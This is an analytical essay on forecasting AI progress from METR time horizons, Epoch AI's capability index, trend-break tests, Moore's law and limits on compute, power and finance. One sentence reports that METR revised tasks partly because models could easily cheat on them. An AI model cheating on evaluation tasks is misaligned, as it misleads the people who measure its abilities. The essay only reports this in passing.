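Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new result can slightly change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Forecasters should therefore download the whole series each time they update their data, instead of adding new values to an old copy.

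The index can also misjudge particular models. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model. A specialised model may get a low score even if it excels in its own field. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that this happens more with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The index may therefore understate how far behind open-weight models are.

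### Equal multiples of task length are not equal gains

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than the ECI because it uses human working time. But the logistic curve behind it assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's data, covering 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve:

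logit(p) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, α is the model's ability, and β sets how sharply success falls with difficulty. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and here it can flatten but never fall. All the models share the same f. In a second version of the analysis, each task also has its own difficulty, and a group of related tasks can all be unusually hard or unusually easy.

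That second version also accounts for the tendency of a model's repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Repeating a task therefore adds less information than the same number of independent attempts would.

The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between two and 30 minutes. Tasks in that stretch were about equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase in length adds less difficulty there than higher on the scale. To test the new curve, the researchers predicted results for groups of tasks left out of the fit. Both versions of the new curve did better than the straight-line method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the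 difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Suppose difficulty rises by one unit with each doubling of task length, except for a flatter stretch between two and 32 minutes, where each doubling adds only a quarter of a unit. If models gain one unit of ability every six months, their horizon doubles every six months until it reaches two minutes, then leaps to 32 minutes in the next six, because one unit of ability covers four doublings in that stretch. After that, it doubles every six months again. The models improved steadily throughout, but a forecaster who fitted a line around the leap would expect far too much growth afterwards.

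Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential growth. Their estimates of ability, rescaled to fit METR's axis, almost coincided with METR's original horizons (an R² of 0.996). Their corrected horizons matched METR's less closely. A model's estimated ability depends on its results across all the tasks, so one flat stretch does not distort it much. METR's straight line therefore seems to be a good record of how fast ability on these tasks grew, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

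Extending the line is riskier, because Nguyen and Fithian analysed tasks of up to about 30 hours and see no reason why longer ones must follow the same pattern. Another flat stretch, where longer tasks are barely harder, at say one to four weeks would make horizons rise sharply without any acceleration in ability. A steep stretch would make them stall.

Human completion times can also stretch the scale. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Raising every model's horizon by roughly the same percentage hardly changes the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change it, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out, because METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals. Suppose the people who attempted the 16-hour tasks work twice as fast as those who attempted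 the one-hour tasks. The slower group would then need 32 hours for a "16-hour" task. Progress from one hour to 16 would be five doublings instead of four, and the true doubling time would be 20% shorter than measured.

### What happened when METR changed its tasks

In January 2026 METR enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 models, and some of their time horizons changed a lot.

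| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for older models fell and those for recent models rose, which made the trend steeper. Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, 877 days apart, the original figures give 4.7 doublings, or one every 187 days. The revised figures for the same two models give 5.9, or one every 148 days.

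METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found probably explains why the GPT-4 estimates moved so much. Both old horizons lie in that stretch, where a small change in success rates moves the 50% point a long way. GPT-4o shows the same sensitivity. METR had also changed its testing software, and on identical tasks GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new.

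Three of the four new estimates in the table fall within the old 95% confidence intervals, and the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 is just below its interval. This provides limited reassurance because, as METR explains, those intervals describe what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, so the revised suite measures a slightly different quantity.

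The larger suite narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 went from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and the best models were already completing most of the suite. When a model rarely fails, there is little evidence of where its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on how analysts draw the curve. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). By May, METR had warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

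The new tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November raised the ceiling. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended work. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none of the evaluations useful. Models have plenty of room to improve on such a task, but scoring it takes expert time and judgement.

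Longer tasks solve the ceiling problem but make new results harder to compare with old ones. A 12-hour horizon from the old suite and a 27-hour horizon from the new one can go on the same trend line without adjustment only if the two suites give similar results for the same models. Checking this requires several models with scores on both suites. If the new suite gives horizons about 30% lower for all of them, one adjustment is enough. If the gap widens for stronger models, the suites have different slopes, and joining them creates a trend break that has nothing to do with AI progress.

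### Checks to make before fitting a line

**Distance from the ceiling.** A forecaster can start by counting how many tasks the best model still fails. A model that scores 95% on a 100-question test fails only five, and the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 89% to 98%. That range spans 1.8 logits, or about ten months of progress at the pace of the invented models in the first table, so a forecaster can no longer tell from the test whether the latest model is ahead of or behind the trend.

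**Label errors.** Many tests have a real ceiling below 100% because some of their official answers are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors of some kind. If 4% of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 96%. An improvement from 90% to 95% on that test looks like a gain of 0.75 logits, but dividing both scores by 0.96 first gives 93.8% and 99.0%, a gain of 1.85 logits. Ignoring the errors would hide more than half of the progress. A score well above 96% would be suspicious, since the model may have seen the official answers in training.

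**Stability when tasks change.** The forecaster refits the trend several times, leaving out a different group of related tasks each time, and notes how much the doubling time changes. Related tasks should stay together because a model that fails one often fails the others. This test understates how much the doubling time could change when the next version of the suite will contain harder tasks than any in the current one. METR's January revision is a better guide in that case, since it shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 while keeping most of the tasks.

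Forecasters can check whether equal steps in horizon reflect equal gains in ability by comparing two models' success rates on the same tasks. Suppose the models' horizons differ fourfold and the steepness is 0.69 per doubling. On tasks at the weaker model's horizon, where it succeeds half the time, the stronger model should succeed 80% of the time. If it succeeds only 58% of the time, the fourfold difference overstates the gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found this pattern between models with horizons of four and 15 minutes, whose chances of success were similar at every task length. The forecaster can instead fit the line to estimated ability, then convert the result into hours. The accuracy of the conversion depends on the longest tasks used to make it, so a forecast that goes beyond them needs a wider range.

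## Choosing the data points and the time window

A forecaster using METR's time horizon still has to decide which models to include, what date to give each one, and where the series should start and stop. These choices can matter far more than errors in measuring how long the tasks take humans. When ErnestScribbler varied the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 more than halves the doubling time.

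### Rival doubling times for one series

At least nine doubling times for METR's series are in circulation. The 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues reported a headline figure of 207 days, or about seven months, and noted that the doubling time for models since 2024 seemed to be about four months. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, August 2025) gave separate rates for different periods. METR published fits from three start dates when it revised its task suite in January 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues added the latest figure in November.

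| Published | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2024 to early 2025 | about 120 days |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Whole series | 210 days |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 only | 185 days |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 up to August | 135 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days |
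| METR, January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Public models, new tasks | about 110 days |

A doubling time of 210 days means 11-fold growth over two years, while one of 89 days means almost 300-fold growth. The figures are also easy to confuse. Newsroom America reported that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but that was the rate since 2024, and the headline figure was seven months. A doubling time is of little use to a forecaster without its start date, end date and task suite.

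### A hindcast from March 2025

In March 2025 the best public model had a time horizon of about one hour. A forecaster predicting the time horizon for November 2026, 20 months later, could have used either of the rates in the original paper. Doubling every seven months gives 2.9 doublings and a horizon of about 7 hours, while doubling every four months gives five doublings and a horizon of 32 hours.

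Public models in fact reached up to 27 hours, which is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The faster rate's forecast was 19% too high, while the slower rate's was too low by a factor of 3.7.

METR changed its tasks in between, but the seven-month forecast would have been right only if the new tasks gave horizons 3.7 times as long as the old ones, and if anything they seem to give shorter ones. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months since March 2025, it would have reached 47 hours. The measured horizon was shorter, which could be because growth was slower early in the period or because the new tasks give shorter horizons than the old ones.

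### Why the faster rate was weak evidence at the time

The four-month rate rested on about six models. They appear below with their horizons from Epoch AI's copy of METR's original data.

| Model | Release | Horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.7 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 29.6 |
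| o1 | December 2024 | 39.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56.1 |

A line fitted to the logarithms of these six values gives a doubling time of 123 days, with a 95% interval from 90 to 193 days. Removing GPT-4o, a model from the start of the window, raises the doubling time to 151 days, with an interval from 113 to 229 days that includes the long-run figure of 207. It also halves the forecast for November 2026, from 32 hours to 16.

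GPT-4o may not belong in the list. The version in Epoch AI's table came out in November 2024, when the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had a horizon three times as long. GPT-4o counts as a frontier model only if the forecaster dates it from the release of its first version in May.

Those intervals are also too narrow. They were calculated as if each horizon were known exactly, although METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone ran from 29 to 93 minutes. They also don't account for people becoming interested in this window because growth in it looked fast. The growth may be exaggerated because the first four models had horizons between 9 and 30 minutes, inside the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

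In March 2025, a forecaster had good reason to take the faster rate seriously but not to rely on it alone. Weighting the two rates equally on the log scale would have given a central forecast of about 15 hours.

Even shorter windows can give absurd results. The blog *AGI Progress Journal* compared GPT-5.2, which had a time horizon of 394 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 56 days later and had a horizon of 870 minutes. The horizon had doubled 1.14 times, so the blog reported a "local doubling time" of 49 days. METR's later 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is below GPT-5.2's horizon, which would mean no growth, and the upper end would mean a doubling every 17 days. The blog also fitted an accelerating curve, on which AI would pass 60 hours in July 2026. Four months after that, the longest horizon METR had reported for a public model was still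 27 hours.

### Which models to include

Kwa and colleagues fitted their trend to frontier models only, which suits a question about the best system available. A fit to all models describes the typical system, and its slope can change for reasons unrelated to progress. Suppose the leading models' time horizon doubles every six months. At first the testers measure only those models, but two years later they also test a cheap version of each one, with a quarter of its horizon. A quarter is two doublings lower, so including the cheap versions lowers the average on the log scale by one doubling. The average therefore rises by three doublings in two years instead of four, and the doubling time looks like eight months.

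Keeping only the models that set records, however, favors those whose horizons METR happened to overestimate. An overestimated model then keeps out later models that are actually slightly better. A busy period of releases also produces more records, which can look like faster progress.

To check for such effects, Epoch AI prepared each series in its 2026 study of acceleration in four ways. It used:

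- models that beat every earlier model
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- daily values on a line drawn between successive records, so that a burst of releases would not count as extra progress.

Its main conclusions were the same each time.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) used a more arbitrary rule for choosing models in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They kept the ten models with "gpt" in their names from METR's list of 32 and fitted an exponential to those models' 80% horizons. They extended the trend to 2030, when it would make AI about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4.

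The rule excludes every Claude model, as well as OpenAI's own o1 and o3. It leaves no data points between GPT-4o and August 2025, when reasoning models became the frontier models. GPT-3 is also missing because it appears in the data as "davinci-002". But the rule includes gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with less than a third of GPT-5's horizon.

The selection made little difference in this case. A fit to the ten models gave a doubling time of about seven months, and a fit to all 32 in the same paper gave 6.8 months, with an interval from 6.0 to 7.8. Over a span as long as 2019 to 2025, the slope is largely determined by the earliest and latest models, GPT-2 and the GPT-5 generation. The choice of window mattered more. METR's fit to models since 2023 had a doubling time of only 4.3 months for the 50% horizon, so the projection to 2030 assumes that the recent faster pace will not last.

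### Which date to give each model

Most forecasters date a model by its public release, although its developer finished training it earlier. A constant delay would shift the line sideways without changing its slope, but real delays vary. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and held back the largest version until November. With the horizons in Epoch AI's copy of the data, the doubling time between GPT-2 and o3 is about 202 days if GPT-2 is dated to February and 178 days if it is dated to November.

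The date assigned to o3 has an even larger effect on the rates for single years. OpenAI previewed the model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Greenblatt used release dates, so o3 counted towards 2025. Comparing the best models at the start and end of each period roughly reproduces the published rates. Those models are the November 2023 version of GPT-4 (8.6 minutes), o1 in December 2024 (39 minutes) and GPT-5 in August 2025 (137 minutes). The table shows how these rates change if o3, at 91 minutes, is moved to its preview date.

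| Date used for o3 | Doubling time in 2024 | Doubling time in 2025, to August |
|---|---|---|
| Release, April 2025 | 185 days | 129 days |
| Preview, December 2024 | 120 days | 390 days |

Progress sped up in 2025 if OpenAI's model is dated by its release, but slowed to less than a third of its 2024 pace if the model is dated by its preview. The release date is easier to defend because the model OpenAI released was not identical to the one it had previewed. Still, a forecaster who sees the pace change between two calendar years should check whether the change depends on one model's date.

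METR's public chart is also an incomplete record of the most capable models, as METR warns readers. For part of 2026, the chart had no horizon for GPT-5.5, whose Pro version had set a record on the ECI that April. It also leaves out models that developers use internally but have not released. If the delay between internal use and release shrinks from six months to three over two years, the public series shows 27 months of progress in 24 months, and an internal doubling time of six months looks like 5.3. Outsiders can rarely correct for this. Even METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress there had sped up, appeared with most of its key evidence redacted.

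### Testing for a trend break without hunting for one

Random scatter makes some stretches of any series steeper than others, so a forecaster who looks for a trend break will usually find something that resembles one. If a forecaster runs independent tests at ten dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

The simplest protection is to choose the date before fitting anything, for a reason that doesn't come from the series itself. A forecaster could reasonably choose September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, but not the month in which the chart seems to turn upwards.

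Epoch AI instead searched for the date when the trend changed. It extended the ECI back to December 2021, which gave 149 models, 17 of which had set a record. It then fitted two connected straight lines to those 17 points, trying 5,000 possible dates for the join. The errors were smallest with the join at 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

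A broken line always fits at least as well as a single line, so Epoch AI compared the two using the AIC and BIC. Both scores fall as the fit improves and rise with each adjustable number in the model, so lower is better. The single line has two such numbers and the broken line has four, including the date of the break.

| | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two connected lines | 43.6 | 47.0 |

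The difference in AIC corresponds to an evidence ratio of e^((48.8 − 43.6)/2), or about 13 to 1 in favour of a break. This ratio is probably too high, because counting the date as a single adjustable number does not fully account for a search over 5,000 dates. Neighbouring dates give almost the same fit, so the search is equivalent to more than one separate test but far fewer than 5,000.

Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times, and the broken line had the better AIC in 90% of the samples. That shows how stable the finding is, but not how often the search would find a break in a series without one. To estimate that, a forecaster can simulate thousands of series with one constant slope and the same amount of scatter, run the full search on each, and count how often the best break improves the fit at least as much as the break in the real data did.

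The resampling also showed that the data only loosely constrain the timing. The 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Using METR's time horizons, Epoch AI put the break in October 2024 and found a speed-up of only 40%.

Predicting data not used in the fit is a stricter test. In its later study, Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, predicted the rest, then added one more observation and repeated. Epoch AI chose the error over the next six months as its main measure before seeing which curve performed best. It also removed observations to see whether the ranking changed.

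Fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions for the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular new rate. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures are weighted heavily towards programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning.

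### Telling a jump from a new slope

A one-off improvement can look like faster growth, although it has very different consequences for a forecast. A model that allows for both is

y = a + b·t + J·D + c·D·(t − t₀)

where t₀ is the date of the possible break and D is 0 before it and 1 after it. J is the size of the jump and c is the change in slope. If J is large and c is close to zero, the forecaster should raise the line but keep the old growth rate. A single line fitted across the jump would turn the one-off gain into a permanently faster rate.

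The ECI seems to have had both a jump and a steeper slope. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis has one trend line for reasoning models, rising by 14 points a year, and another for earlier designs, rising by 6. When the first reasoning models came out on 12 September 2024, their line was 4.7 points higher, or about nine months of progress at the older rate. If that jump had been the only change, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 148. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, so most of the gain over the older trend came from the steeper slope.

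It takes time to tell a one-time jump from a lasting change in pace. In August 2025, Greenblatt thought that year's fast growth in time horizons might be a one-time bump from o3, followed by a pace closer to the historical average. Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes, that rate gives 16 hours by November 2026, well short of 27 hours. METR later revised its tasks and raised GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes, and starting from there the same rate gives 24 hours, which is close. Because the tasks changed, it is hard to say how far off the forecast was.

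### How the start and end dates change the forecast

The table below shows how much the choice of window changes a forecast made in late 2025. It uses the 15 models in Epoch AI's copy of the original horizons that beat every earlier model. Each row starts the fit at a different model. The series ends either on 19 November 2025, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or five days later, with Claude Opus 4.5. The forecasts extend each fitted line to 20 November 2026.

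| First model in the fit | Doubling time, ending 19 November | Doubling time, ending 24 November | Forecast, ending 19 November | Forecast, ending 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (November 2019) | 190 days | 188 days | 10 hours | 11 hours |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 181 days | 173 days | 11 hours | 13 hours |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 148 days | 140 days | 18 hours | 22 hours |
| o3 (April 2025) | 258 days | 164 days | 7 hours | 16 hours |

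Adding Opus 4.5 barely changes the results for the longest window. In the shortest window, which has only five or six models, it cuts the doubling time by more than a third and more than doubles the forecast. A forecaster working on 20 November could have concluded from the bottom row that progress had slowed sharply, and would have had to withdraw the claim within a week.

All eight forecasts are below the 27 hours that METR reported a year later, but other defensible choices would have produced forecasts that were too high. METR uses a slightly longer list of frontier models, and when it fit the original horizons since 2024, it found a doubling time of 109 days. With the revised tasks, the doubling time fell to 89 days. Starting from Opus 4.5's revised horizon of 320 minutes, an 89-day doubling time gives about 90 hours by November 2026, and the 131-day doubling time since 2023 gives 36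 hours.

Forecasts from the same series therefore ranged from 7 to 90 hours. The most recent window came closest in the March 2025 hindcast, but less than a year later, relying on the latest data would have produced the 90-hour forecast. The 2018 estimate of growth in training compute is an earlier example of a fast recent rate that did not last. A forecaster can choose the main window by a rule written down in advance, such as "all frontier models of the past three years, dated by public release", and publish the results for other windows next to it. Windows with only five or six models deserve little weight. If the longer windows still disagree, the forecast range should be wide enough to include their results.

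## Checking what drives the trend: lessons from Moore's law

When several growth rates fit the same data, a forecaster can ask what has produced the growth. A straight line on a log scale often depends on inputs, such as money, researchers or electricity, that have also been growing exponentially. The line stays straight only while those inputs keep growing or something else replaces them. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, is an example that spans about 60 years.

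### Moore's forecast and its revision

In 1965 Gordon Moore, director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the points showed how many components a chip had when the cost per component was lowest, for chips developed between 1959 and 1964. The number had doubled every year. Moore extended the line to 1975 and got 65,000 components. In his article, quoted in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*, he called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but expected it to hold for at least ten years.

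The forecast was about right. Yearly doubling since 1959 had produced a 65,000-fold increase, which Moore (1975) split into three contributing factors in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| Finer lines on the chip | 32-fold | 5.0 |
| Cleverer layouts that waste less space | about 100-fold | 6.7 |
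| All three together | 65,000-fold | 16 |

Better layouts had contributed most to the growth in component counts, but the newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left. Chips could still get larger and lines finer, and those two factors had supplied 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980, although the chart of component counts showed no slowdown yet.

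The two-year pace lasted for decades. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors (tiny electronic switches) in 1971, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, has 80 billion, which amounts to 25 doublings in 51 years.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For about 30 years, smaller transistors were also faster. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained in 1974 why this did not make chips overheat. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

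P = C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed, the number of cycles per second. Suppose engineers shrink every length and the voltage by a factor of 1.4. The capacitance falls by 1.4 as well, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast, so it uses half as much power. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, and the chip gives off the same heat as before. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

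Making transistors smaller and faster without increasing the chip's heat depended on lowering the voltage. Transistors designed for a lower voltage leak more current when they are off, and by the mid-2000s the leakage was so large that the voltage could hardly fall any further. At a fixed voltage, halving a transistor's area with the same gain in speed as before leaves its power unchanged, so a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors and gives off twice as much heat.

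In 1996 Albert Yu, a senior vice-president at Intel, forecast that the company's processors would have a billion transistors and run at 10 GHz by 2011. Intel's fastest chips ran at 0.2 GHz at the time, so the forecast required clock speeds to double every 2.7 years. For six years the forecast looked too cautious. Intel passed 3 GHz in November 2002, more than four years ahead of that pace, and expected the Pentium 4 design to reach 10 GHz eventually. But in 2004 it cancelled a 4 GHz version, and in 2011 its mainstream desktop chips had about a billion transistors, as Yu had predicted, but still ran below 4 GHz.

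Both of Yu's forecasts extended a smooth exponential, and the fit to past data gave no reason to trust one more than the other. But more transistors required smaller features, while faster clocks required lower voltages as well. Chip makers later used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip, which speeds up only programs that can divide their work. The work of training a neural network divides well, so AI developers could benefit from this change more than most users of ordinary software.

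### The research effort behind the line

Keeping transistor density on trend also took more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and finds that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the study, puts the fall in research productivity at about 6.8% a year. At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort every ten years to keep density growing at the same rate.

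Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling added far more components than the first and unsurprisingly took more people. On this view, there is no reason to treat exponential growth as the normal case. The objection changes how to describe the finding, but anyone who extends the density line for another 40 years is still assuming another 18-fold rise in research effort, or a substitute for it.

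### Has Moore's law ended?

In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Moore's law was dead, and within a week Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said it was alive and well. Huang was explaining why graphics chips had become expensive, and some industry estimates show that the cost per transistor has hardly fallen since the early 2010s. This is a serious argument that the law has ended, because Moore's original article was about the number of components at the lowest cost. Gelsinger was talking about the number of transistors, which Intel hoped to raise to a trillion in one package by 2030. Growth in that number had slowed too, and in 2023 Gelsinger put the doubling time at closer to three years.

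The answer can depend on what counts as a chip. Nvidia's B200, announced two years after the H100, joins two pieces of silicon in one package.

| What is counted | H100 (March 2022) | B200 (March 2024) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors in the package | 80 billion | 208 billion | 1.5 years |
| Transistors on one piece of silicon | 80 billion | 104 billion | 5.3 years |

Comparing these two chips overstates the slowdown per piece of silicon, because Nvidia's supplier made both with versions of the same process. Still, a forecast that "Moore's law will continue" could be right or wrong about the same two chips, depending on the measure. By clock speed, the law ended long ago. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 peaks at 6.2 GHz, which is one doubling in 21 years.

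### OpenAI's 2018 trend and the cost arithmetic

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Moore's law, with a two-year doubling time, would have given only a sevenfold increase over the same period. Most of the growth therefore came from developers paying to use more chips for longer, rather than from better chips.

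A 3.4-month doubling time means 11.5-fold growth a year. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, or 1.4 times as much each year, spending still has to grow more than eightfold a year to sustain that growth. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) concluded that the trend could last another 3.5 to 10 years at most, depending on how much developers were willing to spend and how fast computing became cheaper.

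Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put dates on the limit. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP and cost about $450 on Google's chips at full speed. GPT-3 took about 3,600 of them, or $1.65 million. By the end of 2021 the trend called for a model that needed more than a million, at a cost of over $450 million. Extending the line gave these dates:

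| Date | Cost of the largest training run on the trend |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, the cost of the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion, a year of the Apollo programme at the same share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | The entire US GDP |

Cheaper chips would barely have changed this. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost of the largest run would double every 4.0 months instead of every 3.4 and would pass US GDP in May 2027. An estimate based on the supply of chips gave a similar result. By December 2025 one model would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years, and even a tenfold error in the number of chips would have moved that date by only a year. When growth is this fast, a forecaster needs only a rough idea of the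 limit to know that the trend will break soon.

### What compute growth did next

The trend had already broken. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* estimates that the largest training run less than doubled in size between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. On Lohn and Musser's trend line, the largest model at GPT-3's release should have used 20,000 petaFLOPS-days, 5.5 times as many as GPT-3 did, although they describe the pace as more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3.

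Growth then slowed but remained exponential. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold), a doubling every 5.2 months. The largest run in that estimate is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Continuing Lohn and Musser's trend line to that date would have required about 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP, 900 times as much.

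The critics were right about the 3.4-month doubling time, but some of them overestimated the effects of its end. *On AI and Compute* describes an argument by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that if huge increases in compute had driven AI progress, that pace of progress was also unsustainable. Lohn and Musser expected researchers to turn towards specific applications and away from ever more compute. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. But fivefold annual growth in compute was still enough to produce much larger models, and capability on the ECI rose faster after 2024 than before.

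Lohn and Musser had also considered whether algorithmic progress could replace compute, and judged it too slow. They relied on image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet was falling only about 1.7-fold a year. The later estimates for language models, threefold to sixfold a year, made algorithmic progress look like a much stronger substitute. A forecaster who took the image-recognition figure as typical would have expected a sharper slowdown than the one that came.

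### Chips, power and finance in 2026

Bogaart and colleagues report that yearly growth in newly added computing capacity has fallen from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold, a doubling every nine months. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation of chips.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers also doubled every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, contributing about equally to that growth. Raw operations per second can understate the gain from better chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

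Electricity use is growing almost as fast as computing. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and its *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record power capacity. These rates imply that computing per watt improves about 1.4-fold a year and that the rest of the growth requires more power. One of the largest sites, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. At ten months per doubling, a site ten times larger would follow in 33 months and need the output of 11 large nuclear reactors.

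Money may be a tighter limit for some companies. Epoch AI compared capital spending with operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Since early 2023 their spending has grown about 70% a year and their cash flow 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already done so by early 2026, but on current trends Microsoft's would not until the third quarter of 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that analysts raised their forecast of AI capital spending for the year from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

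Companies can keep spending beyond that point by using savings, borrowing or selling shares. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors lent nearly $50 billion for data centres and chips that Anthropic would use. Anthropic had announced the plan when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. The chip maker Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of the debt. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without that guarantee, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. These loans are good evidence for the near term, but they involve only one company, whose suppliers profit from the project and carry much of the risk.

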